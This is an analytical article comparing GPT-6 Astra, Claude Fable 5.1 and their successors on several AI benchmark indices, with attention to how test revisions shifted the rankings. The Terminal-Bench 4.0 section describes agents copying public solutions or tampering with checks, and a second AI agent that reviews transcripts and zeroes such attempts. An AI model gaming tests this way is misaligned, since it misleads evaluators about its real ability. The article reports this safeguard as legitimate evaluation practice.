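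Dividing output tokens by speed gives a rough estimate of how long a model spends writing per task. With the speeds of 20 October, it is about 7 minutes for Astra (27,000 ÷ 66) and 12 minutes for Fable 5.1 (49,600 ÷ 69). The Fable 5.1 estimate uses a token count converted to OpenAI's tokens, because the speed is measured in them. Anthropic's own count of 78,000 would give 19 minutes, which is too high. Artificial Analysis's own figures were 12.5 minutes for Fable 5.1 on 22 September and 8.8 minutes for Astra on 24 September. By these figures, Astra takes about 30% less time than Fable 5.1 and costs 57% less.

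These times already include reasoning, so adding the wait for the first token would count the reasoning twice. They leave out the time spent reading input at each turn, network delays, and the time tools take to run. On AA-Briefcase in June, tools took about 12% of the total time. Fable 5.1 takes more turns than Astra, at least on GDPval-AA v2, so it probably loses more time to these steps, and its real disadvantage may be larger than estimated.

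Later speeds are not directly comparable with these, because Artificial Analysis changed its method on 3 November. It began to measure speed over the whole request, including the wait, and to count each developer's own tokens. It also added tasks with many turns. Under the new method, it put Astra at 37 tokens per second on 10 November and 45 on 23 November. Neither figure shows that Astra had slowed since October. The new method also favours Anthropic, because it now counts about 1.6 times as many tokens for the same text from a Claude model.

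### Why the same model costs more under each version

Artificial Analysis put Astra's cost at $1.67 per task on launch day, $3.26 under version 4.3 and $6.24 under version 5, which came out in October. The cost rose because the tasks became longer and the long ones accounted for more of the average. OpenAI did not raise its prices during that time.

| At max effort | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
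|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, cost per task | $1.67 | $3.26 | $6.24 |
| Fable 5.1, cost per task | $3.76 | $7.63 | About $13 |
| Astra's cost as a share of Fable 5.1's | 44% | 43% | About 48% |
| Astra, output tokens for the full run | 42 million | 60 million | 54.3 million |
| Fable 5.1, output tokens for the full run | 143.7 million | 188 million | – |
| Astra, cost of the full run | $3,013 | $5,324 | – |
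| Fable 5.1, cost of the full run | – | $13,129 | – |

The full-run figures for version 4.3 come from September pages that already used version 4.3.2, which had the same tests. The $13 for Fable 5.1 is an estimate based on Artificial Analysis's figures under version 5, which listed the model's cheapest setting at $4.47 per task and its most expensive at 2.9 times as much.

Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, the combined weight of tests in which a model works with tools over many turns fell from 50% to 40%. But AA-Briefcase, which has thousands of source files and a limit of 500 turns, took much of the weight previously given to shorter jobs. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has harder tasks than the edition it replaced. GDP.pdf, the test on professional documents, raised input costs because each question comes with an average of 46 pages of text and images. GPQA Diamond, a set of short multiple-choice questions,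 was dropped.

Version 5 raised the weight of tests with many turns to 60%. It added FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change the code of open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific research tasks, each with a weight of 15%. It removed GDPval-AA v2 and two tests in which a model answers without a long series of turns, SciCode and AA-LCR.

The November speed figures can be used to check this explanation. On 10 November, Astra took 23.3 minutes per task at 37 tokens per second, or about 52,000 output tokens. The figures of 23 November, 19.2 minutes and 45 tokens per second, give the same result. Astra therefore produced almost twice as many output tokens per task as under version 4.3, and its cost per task also nearly doubled, from $3.26 to $6.24. At $50 per million, 52,000 output tokens cost $2.60, or about 41% of the $6.24, the same share as under version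 4.3.

Most of the remaining cost is for input tokens. Over the full run of version 5, Astra processed 1.68 billion input tokens, about 31 for each output token. Even if all the input had come from the cache at $1.00 per million tokens, it would have cost $1,680, compared with about $2,700 for output.

Total output tokens fell under version 5 even though the average task grew, because the index has fewer short questions. AA-Omniscience shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000, and a selection of 1,000 questions replaced the 2,158 from Humanity's Last Exam. The totals measure how much work Artificial Analysis gives a model, so they are useful for comparing models within one version but are a poor guide to what a typical task costs.

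Costs, like scores, are not comparable between versions, but the ratio of the two models' costs has been much steadier. Astra already cost 44% as much as Fable 5.1 on 3 September, when it trailed by five points, so the change of tests brought it level on score without making it cheaper relative to Fable 5.1.

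## Results as a coding agent

Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate Coding Agent Index, which averages scores from three programming tests. GPT-6 Astra caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 on this index too. It trailed by 67 to 70 on 3 September and tied at 62 on 9 September, after Artificial Analysis had revised all three tests.

### Testing a model together with its tool

For the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis runs each model in a programming tool that customers can use, rather than in the plain harness it uses for every model in the Intelligence Index. Astra runs in OpenAI's Codex, and Fable 5.1 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code. Artificial Analysis's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes each row of the ranking as "an agent variant, not a model".

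The tool also manages the record of a long session when it outgrows what the model can read at once. OpenAI introduced a new method for this along with Astra, which lets Codex keep searchable notes instead of repeatedly compressing the session into a summary. At launch, customers had to switch this feature on, so the same model could score differently once the feature became the default.

Part of any gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 may therefore come from differences between Codex and Claude Code. Running one model in several tools would measure that part. Artificial Analysis did this with an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode, and charted the results on the Chinese edition of its index page, *编程智能体基准测试*. Its September article on Astra doesn't include such a comparison.

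The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, runs all models in one plain terminal tool, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The Coding Agent Index is closer to the choice a software team faces, because the team will use the model and tool together.

### The three tests

The version in force on 9 September, 1.5, had these tests:

| Test | What the agent has to do | Tasks | When an attempt passes |
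|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Add a feature to an existing program or repair it | 113 | The new code passes the test programs |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 66 | The result passes every check |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Answer questions about how a program's code works | 124 | The answer meets every criterion in a rubric |

The agent makes three attempts at each task. A test's score is the share of attempts that pass, and the index is the plain average of the three scores:

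index = (DeepSWE + Terminal-Bench + SWE-Atlas-QnA) / 3

Each test counts for a third of the index regardless of how many tasks it has, so one Terminal-Bench task is worth about 0.5 index points and a task on either of the other tests is worth about 0.3.

**DeepSWE**, from the company Datacurve, covers 91 projects in five programming languages. One task is to make fd, a program for finding files, sort its results by several criteria at once. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch instead of adapting changes that programmers had already published, so models can't have seen the solutions in training. According to its launch text, the instructions are about half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older test, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code. Artificial Analysis blocks internet access while models work on the tasks.

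**Terminal-Bench 4.0** allows internet access, and its tasks, checks and model solutions are all public, so an agent could download an answer. To catch this, a second agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, reads the full record of every successful attempt, according to Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*. An attempt scores zero if the tested agent copied a solution or tampered with the checks, but not if it only read documentation or searched for the solution without finding it.

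**SWE-Atlas-QnA** comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests. The agent traces how a program behaves and explains it in writing, and a language model grades the explanation. The 124 questions have 1,306 criteria, an average of about 10.5 each. An answer fails if it misses any criterion, as on GDP.pdf, or if the agent changes any of the project's files.

### The launch-day result: 67 against 70

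Version 1.4 was still in force on 3 September. Astra's 67 put it roughly level with Claude Opus 5, the older Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, as OODA Loop reported. A comparison by a software company, Arbisoft's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), gives the details as they stood on Artificial Analysis's site on 7 September:

| Version 1.4 | Astra in Codex | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code |
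|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.0 | 67% | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83% | 89% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 51% | 56% |
| **Coding Agent Index** | **67** | **70** |
| Cost per task | $4.72 | $9.18 |
| Tokens per task | 4.0 million | 7.1 million |
| Time per task | 26.8 minutes | 24.0 minutes |

The three scores average 67.0 for Astra and 70.3 for Fable 5.1, which matches the published totals. Fable 5.1 led because it scored higher on command-line work and explaining code. The two scored nearly the same on DeepSWE, which requires the agent to write a working change. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that an agent can be good at understanding a project but less reliable at changing it, which is a reason to read the three scores separately.

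OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date" in its launch announcement, but the announcement's table put Opus 5 ahead on the Coding Agent Index, at 68.1, followed by Fable 5 at 67.2, Astra at 67.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.1. OpenAI left Fable 5.1's score blank, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had not mentioned the index in its article on that model two days earlier. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's software engineering ranking also puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra.

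Astra's results were stronger on cost. According to the launch-day text that Willison quoted, Astra scored two points higher than Sol at about the same cost per task, and matched Fable 5's score at less than half the cost.

### The result of 9 September: both at 62

Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.5 of the index between 7 and 9 September, the sixth version since the index began in May. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1, and DeepSWE moved to version 1.1, which has the same tasks but checks the finished code in a clean, separate environment. Artificial Analysis also changed the grading of SWE-Atlas-QnA to follow Scale AI's published method, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

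| Agent | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 67 | 62 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68 | 60 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 55 | −10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code | About 67 | 54 | About −13 |

Astra's index score fell the least. Its Terminal-Bench score fell from 83% to 56%, but its DeepSWE score rose by one point and its SWE-Atlas-QnA score rose from 51% to 62%. The new marking is the only change that Artificial Analysis lists for SWE-Atlas-QnA, so it probably added almost four points to Astra's index score. The effect of the new marking on Fable 5.1 is less clear. In October, Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the criteria to make verdicts more consistent and began taking five votes on each, which suggests that the September marking was still somewhat inconsistent.

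The article of 9 September gives only the total for Fable 5.1, whose three scores must add up to about 186. OpenAI lists it at 67.4% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which would leave about 63% for SWE-Atlas-QnA. Using the 52.0% that Artificial Analysis measured on Terminal-Bench for the Intelligence Index instead would leave about 67%. Fable 5.1 was therefore probably at least as good as Astra at explaining code. These are rough estimates, because OpenAI's DeepSWE figures can differ from Artificial Analysis's by several points.

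Under version 1.4, Fable 5.1's three scores totaled ten points more than Astra's. Fable 5.1 had led by six points on the old Terminal-Bench but was probably level with Astra or up to four points behind on the new edition, so the change of edition probably removed six to ten points of that lead.

The launch-day gap and the tie are both imprecise. If all attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error under version 1.5 would be about three points on each index score and nearly five on the difference between two scores. The real margin may be narrower because all agents face the same tasks. Even so, the index can't reliably separate Astra from Fable 5.1, or either of them from Opus 5, but Astra's lead over Sol is large enough to take seriously.

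Fallbacks could also have affected the tie. When a substitute model finishes an attempt, Artificial Analysis scores it like any other attempt. Vals AI found a six-point drop on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when it counted such attempts as failures. Terminal-Bench 2.1 makes up one third of the Coding Agent Index, so the same drop would lower the index by two points.

### Where the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from

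Artificial Analysis published all three scores for Astra and Sol on 9 September:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 56% | 37% | +19 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62% | 54% | +8 | +2.7 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68% | 72% | −4 | −1.3 |
| **Average** | **62.0** | **54.3** | | **+7.7** |

The average lead is 7.7 points, but the published totals of 62 and 55 differ by 7. Rounding can explain the discrepancy. Sol's printed scores average 54.3, but with their unpublished decimals the average could be as high as 54.8, which rounds to 55. If so, the true lead is between 6.7 and 8 points.

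Most of Astra's gain comes from Terminal-Bench, the test on which it also gained a great deal in the Intelligence Index. On DeepSWE, Astra scored four points lower than Sol. This difference could be chance, since the margin of error on the difference between two scores of 339 attempts each is about seven points. OpenAI reports the opposite order for the same version of the test, with Astra at 74.1% and Sol at 72.7%, but it uses the best result from any effort level. These results give a team that mainly wants features added to existing programs little reason to pay for Astra instead of Sol.

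### Why Terminal-Bench gives 56% here and 59% in the Intelligence Index

Both indices use the same 66 tasks and three attempts per task. The difference between 56% and 59.1% is six or seven successful attempts out of 198, so it could be due to chance.

The main known difference is the harness, which is mini-SWE-agent in the Intelligence Index and Codex in the Coding Agent Index. The results offer no evidence that a developer's own tool helps:

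| Model and edition of Terminal-Bench | Neutral harness | Developer's tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 4.0 | 59.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.0 | 39.9% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2.1 | 91.4% | 89% |

All three models scored two or three points lower in their developer's tool. Each gap could be due to chance, but because all three are in the same direction, they may have a common cause. Codex and Claude Code might handle these jobs slightly less well than a plain harness. The review for cheating could also have turned some successes into zeros, if Artificial Analysis was less strict in the Intelligence Index. Either way, a similar drop in both tools would not favour either developer.

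### Cost and tokens

Astra cost $7.09 per task under version 1.5 at max effort. Artificial Analysis put that about 40% below Fable 5.1, 30% below Opus 5 and 15% above Sol, which implies costs of about $11.80, $10.10 and $6.20 respectively. It also reported that Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in the index, a third as many as Sol.

Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol at 2.5 times the prices, which would have made it about 17% cheaper if both used the same mix of token types. It was 15% more expensive, so a larger share of its tokens must have been expensive kinds, such as output. This would happen if Astra takes fewer turns, because it would then save mostly on rereading the record, which has the lowest price per token.

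Nearly all of the tokens counted come from rereading. Under version 1.4, Fable 5.1 used 7.1 million tokens per task and cost $9.18, or $1.29 per million. New input costs $10 per million tokens, output $50 and cache reads $0.25, so at least 89% of the tokens must have been cache reads. At Anthropic's earlier cache price of $1.00, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $14 per task, and Astra would have cost a third as much instead of half. The price cut probably also explains why Fable 5.1 was cheaper than Fable 5 on this index but more expensive on the Intelligence Index.

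Astra's cost per task rose by half between the two versions, from $4.72 to $7.09, probably because of the harder Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis averaged costs over all attempts in version 1.5, so Terminal-Bench made up 22% of the cost average, although it made up one-third of the score. If version 1.4 used the same method and the other two tests cost as much as before, each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task must have cost at least $9.

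Under version 1.4, Astra used 44% fewer tokens than Fable 5.1 but took almost three minutes longer per task. A token total that consists mostly of cache reads is a poor guide to time because reading from the cache is quick. The measured time also includes running commands and waiting for the developer's servers.

The dollar figures are API prices. Many programmers instead use Codex and Claude Code through a subscription, so the cost of a task depends on how much of the plan's allowance it uses.

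## Whether the revisions favoured Astra, and how the ranking held up

GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on both of Artificial Analysis's indices on 3 September and had tied it on both by 9 September, after the company changed the tests in both. From 4 September, some users suspected that the first result had prompted the change. A tie between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol looked wrong to people who had used both, and the critics thought Artificial Analysis had hurried out a new index to match its readers' expectations. Some of them agreed that Astra was much better than Sol and that the old index was a poor measure, but still thought it unscientific to change a test because of an unwelcome result.

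Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and a noisy test puts it ahead half the time. A tester who accepts a win for the new model but switches to a second test after a loss will report a win 75% of the time (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2). The rule for when to switch creates this bias, even if both tests are fair.

Artificial Analysis said instead that the leading models were improving too fast for it to keep holding back updates, and that it wanted harder tests and more private ones. It had been building parts of version 5 for months, and version 4 was already eight months old. Its announcement does not mention the tie between Astra and Sol.

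The company had not always held back index updates around launches. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9, nearly five points above any other developer's best model, and a week later it introduced version 4.1. That revision can hardly have favoured OpenAI, because on its most heavily weighted test, GDPval-AA v2, which covers office documents, Artificial Analysis rated Fable 5 at 1,818 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,531.

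### Tests the company already had

Artificial Analysis had launched AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA in June and July, and did not create them for Astra. On 3 September, the model's results page, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, listed both among nine evaluations that did not count towards the index. Others covered legal work, spreadsheet analysis, visual reasoning and following instructions.

This defence is only partial, because the company could see scores on these tests before it decided which to add and how much weight to give them. With nine candidate tests and a free choice of weights, it could have produced several different rankings. There is no evidence that it aimed for a particular one, but an outsider can't rule that out.

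There is more reason to suspect that version 4.3 favoured Astra than that version 4.2 did. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, and OpenAI had included both among the five opening charts of its launch announcement four days earlier. Version 5 added a third benchmark from those charts, Terminal-Bench-Science.

The overlap may have an innocent explanation, since a developer and a tester who both want new, difficult tests will often pick the same ones. These tests also don't always suit OpenAI's models. By 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on AutomationBench-AA with 78%. Astra had scored 59% and 69% on them, respectively, in September.

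### Which changes helped Astra

Most of the September changes moved Astra up relative to Fable 5.1, though most also had a justification that did not depend on Astra:

| Change | Justification | Model that gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond removed | Leading models all near the maximum | Fable 5.1, slightly |
| AA-Briefcase added at 15% | Private, in use since June | Unclear |
| GDP.pdf added at 10% | Long professional documents | Astra |
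| GDPval-AA v2 cut from 20% to 10% | More weight for private tests | Probably Astra |
| τ³-Banking cut from 14% to 5%, then removed | More weight for private tests | Probably Astra |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced by 4.0 | Fable 5.1 already at 91.4% | Astra |
| AutomationBench-AA added at 5% | Private, in use since July | Probably Astra |

Removing GPQA Diamond did not help Astra. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 2.3 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on that test. Taking it out of version 4.1.1 and dividing its weight proportionally among the other tests would have widened Fable 5.1's lead from 4.5 points to 4.9.

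The effect of AA-Briefcase is harder to judge. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis had already published a rating of 1,694 for Fable 5.1, the highest on the test, so the company knew it was adding a test that Anthropic's models did well on. But adding it could still shrink Fable 5.1's overall lead if the model's margin on the test was smaller than its margin on the rest of the index, which was equivalent to about 90 Elo points, or 4.5 points on the index's scale.

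The cuts to τ³-Banking, the customer-service test, are the hardest to defend. Strong models still had plenty of room to improve on it, so saturation is no reason to drop it. A preference for private tests would also be a weak justification, because Artificial Analysis added GDP.pdf, a public test, at 10%.

All the leading models scored lower under version 4.3 than under version 4.1.1, but Astra lost the least:

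| Model, at max effort | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | 14 |

The revisions helped Astra but not OpenAI's models in general, since Sol lost the most. Either Astra is better at the kind of work the new tests measure, or the choice of tests happened to favour it.

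Only Artificial Analysis knows whether Astra's low score determined the date of the update. The main parts of the revision existed before Astra came out, so the charge that the company built a new index around the model is wrong. It is fair, though, to criticise the company for choosing the timing and the weights after seeing the scores.

### Revising on a fixed schedule

Some users proposed that Artificial Analysis commit to revising the index at set intervals, regardless of the latest scores. This would remove the bias in the example above. A tester who moves on to the second test after a win as well as a loss reports a win for the new model half the time, which is the correct rate.

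Under a schedule, though, a test that became too easy within weeks of a strong launch would stay in the index until the next date. A schedule also fixes only the timing, so the company could still choose tests and weights after seeing the scores. To prevent that, it would have to publish the new list and weights before testing the models concerned. An easier safeguard would be to run the old and new versions side by side for a month or two, so that readers could see what each change did.

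On 4 September, Artificial Analysis promised "more incremental releases in the near future" without giving dates, and it released version 4.3 three days later. It also rewrote its launch-day article on Astra at the same web address, so links from 3 September now lead to the 9 September text, which includes the news of the tie.

Later updates were less disruptive. By 22 September the index had reached version 4.3.2, with new editions of AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, and Artificial Analysis still listed Fable 5.1 at 53 and Opus 5 at 51. Along with version 5, the company introduced a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. This makes it easier to compare results across versions, but the index still depends on someone's choice of tests.

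### Other evaluators in September

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own index, put Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering, according to Lee:

| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| General score | 166 | 164 | 162 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 | – |
| Mathematics | 170 | – | – |

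Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI does not average them with weights chosen by hand. It uses a method from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the available results. It then sets the scale so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is a tenth of the gap between those two scores.

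With this method, a benchmark loses influence as models approach a perfect score. ARC-AGI, an early set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The formula gives expected scores of 98.7% for Astra and 98.0% for Fable 5.1, a difference too small to tell us much about which model is better. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the expected scores are 84% and 82%.

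Epoch AI can also add a harder benchmark without lowering every model's score, because the calculation estimates the new benchmark's difficulty. This makes the method better suited than a weighted average to comparisons over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, proposes such comparisons as one of its uses. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, so Epoch AI has a tie to a developer too, though not to OpenAI or Anthropic through this work.

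The choice of benchmarks still matters. Astra's strength in mathematics raises its general score at Epoch AI, while version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index has no dedicated mathematics test. Epoch AI's subject scores use the same scale as its general score. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, Fable 5.1's software engineering score of 167 means that it does as well on programming benchmarks as a model with a general score of 167 should.

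Epoch AI reports a 90% interval with each score, and a rough calculation shows how wide it could be. Suppose a model has results on ten benchmarks with a slope of 0.14, and its benchmark scores typically differ from the formula's predictions by ten percentage points, Epoch AI's starting assumption. In the middle of a benchmark's range, one extra point of capability raises the benchmark score by about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the capability estimate is then about 2.9 points with one benchmark and 0.9 with ten. The 90% interval would be about 1.5 points either way for one model and 2.1 points for the difference between two.

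On these assumptions, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 could be due to chance, but its four-point lead over Sol probably isn't. Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering is also uncertain, because that score uses only some of the benchmarks and so probably has a wider interval.

Arena, a site best known for ranking models by users' votes, ranked Fable 5.1 first on its agent leaderboard, but Fable's error bars overlapped with Astra's, according to a comparison by the software company Improvado. LeMagIT reported that Vals AI, like Artificial Analysis on launch day, found no major advance in Astra. Astra's low first score on the Intelligence Index was therefore not a complete outlier, although Epoch AI's results support the users who thought Astra was clearly better than Sol.

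Evaluators also differ on whether to count answers from the substitute model that responds when Anthropic's safety filter is triggered, as DeepLearning.AI noted about the earlier Fable 5. Two evaluators could therefore use the same tests and rank Fable 5.1 differently.

Overall, a near tie between Astra and Fable 5.1 fits the September rankings better than a clear lead for either model.

### Version 5: Astra pulls ahead of Fable 5.1

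On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 with version 5. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Fable 5.1 scored 49 at max effort and 50 at xhigh, according to its Artificial Analysis page. With both models at max effort, it now trailed Astra by about eight points, although neither developer had updated its model.

Version 5 has nine tests. For the tests that it kept unchanged, the table gives Astra's September scores under version 4.3.

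| Test | Weight | Highest score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,812 Elo | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source programs) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | 63% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual knowledge) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 on the test's combined index | – |
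| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical jobs) | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | 59% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra at high effort, 72% | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | 64% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% | 69% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% | 31% |

The published results account for about five of the eight points between Astra and Fable 5.1. Terminal-Bench-Science contributes the most, 1.8 index points, based on Astra's 12-percentage-point lead over Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's launch figures. Astra's lower hallucination rate adds about 1.1 points if the September rates still hold, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds 0.7. HLE-Diamond, on which Fable 5.1 scored 60%, adds 0.4. AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf together add about 0.5 to 1.4.

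Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase in September and probably on factual accuracy too, so the other three points or so must come from FrontierCode and CritPt. Astra would need to lead by an average of at least 12 percentage points across those two tests.

FrontierCode is the most useful new evidence. Cognition, which developed it, launched this edition on the same day as version 5, so it is newer than both models. Its 132 tasks are private, and the grading depends on whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. Fable 5.1 scored no higher than Astra's 42%.

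To revise CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 physics questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. It also gave models a tool for running code, which they lacked on this test in September. Astra's skill with tools may therefore count for more in version 5.

### Why version 5 only partly checks the tie

Astra's lead in version 5 is not strong evidence that the revisions were right to raise it. Artificial Analysis designed both indices and had described versions 4.2 and 4.3 as early instalments of version 5. Four tests with a combined weight of 35% are the same as in version 4.3, so some agreement between the two was inevitable. The lead would be strong evidence if an unrelated organisation had designed version 5 without knowing the September scores.

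The company also removed GDPval-AA and SciCode, on both of which Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra, and added a science test that OpenAI had featured at Astra's launch. There are good reasons to prefer research tasks to short programming problems, but Artificial Analysis again knew many of the scores when it chose. Users who mainly care about office documents and scientific code have no reason to think that Fable 5.1 got worse in October.

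The choice of version can matter even more for other models. In late October, the best open-weights model was three points behind the leader under version 4.3 but 12 points behind under version 5. That nine-point difference is twice as large as the change that brought Astra level with Fable 5.1 in September.

Version 5 weakens the launch-day result. Fable 5.1's 4.5-point lead depended on tests that Artificial Analysis has since largely replaced, and that lead has not reappeared under any later version. Both models' averages of 53 were correct for version 4.3, but this tie did not mean that they would stay level when the tests changed.

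### The successors in November

Anthropic regained a clear lead with Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists its score as 65 under version 5.0.1, eight points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis placed second on 17 November, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

| Model, at its highest effort level | Intelligence Index, November | Cost per task |
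|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 in October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 in October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | About $0.94 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest score, but it is expensive to use. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for it than for Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but the cost per task doubled from $13.04. A task takes 44 minutes on average, compared with a median of 13 minutes for comparable models.

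GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same per token as Fable 5.2. It did not improve on GPT-6 Astra in the Coding Agent Index. Its hallucination rate was 59%, up from GPT-6 Astra's 51%, which had been one of that model's main strengths in September. Artificial Analysis revised the questions between the two tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but it found that most models scored about the same on both sets.

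Evaluators also disagreed about the new models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but judged it bad at software engineering. Their test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and finance.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models performed on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index.

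GPT-6.2 Sol was the more important release for customers who had paid for GPT-6 Astra in September. It matched GPT-6 Astra's 57 points at about 15% of the cost per task. Its list price is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, so if the mix of input and output is similar, it must also use about a quarter fewer tokens per task.
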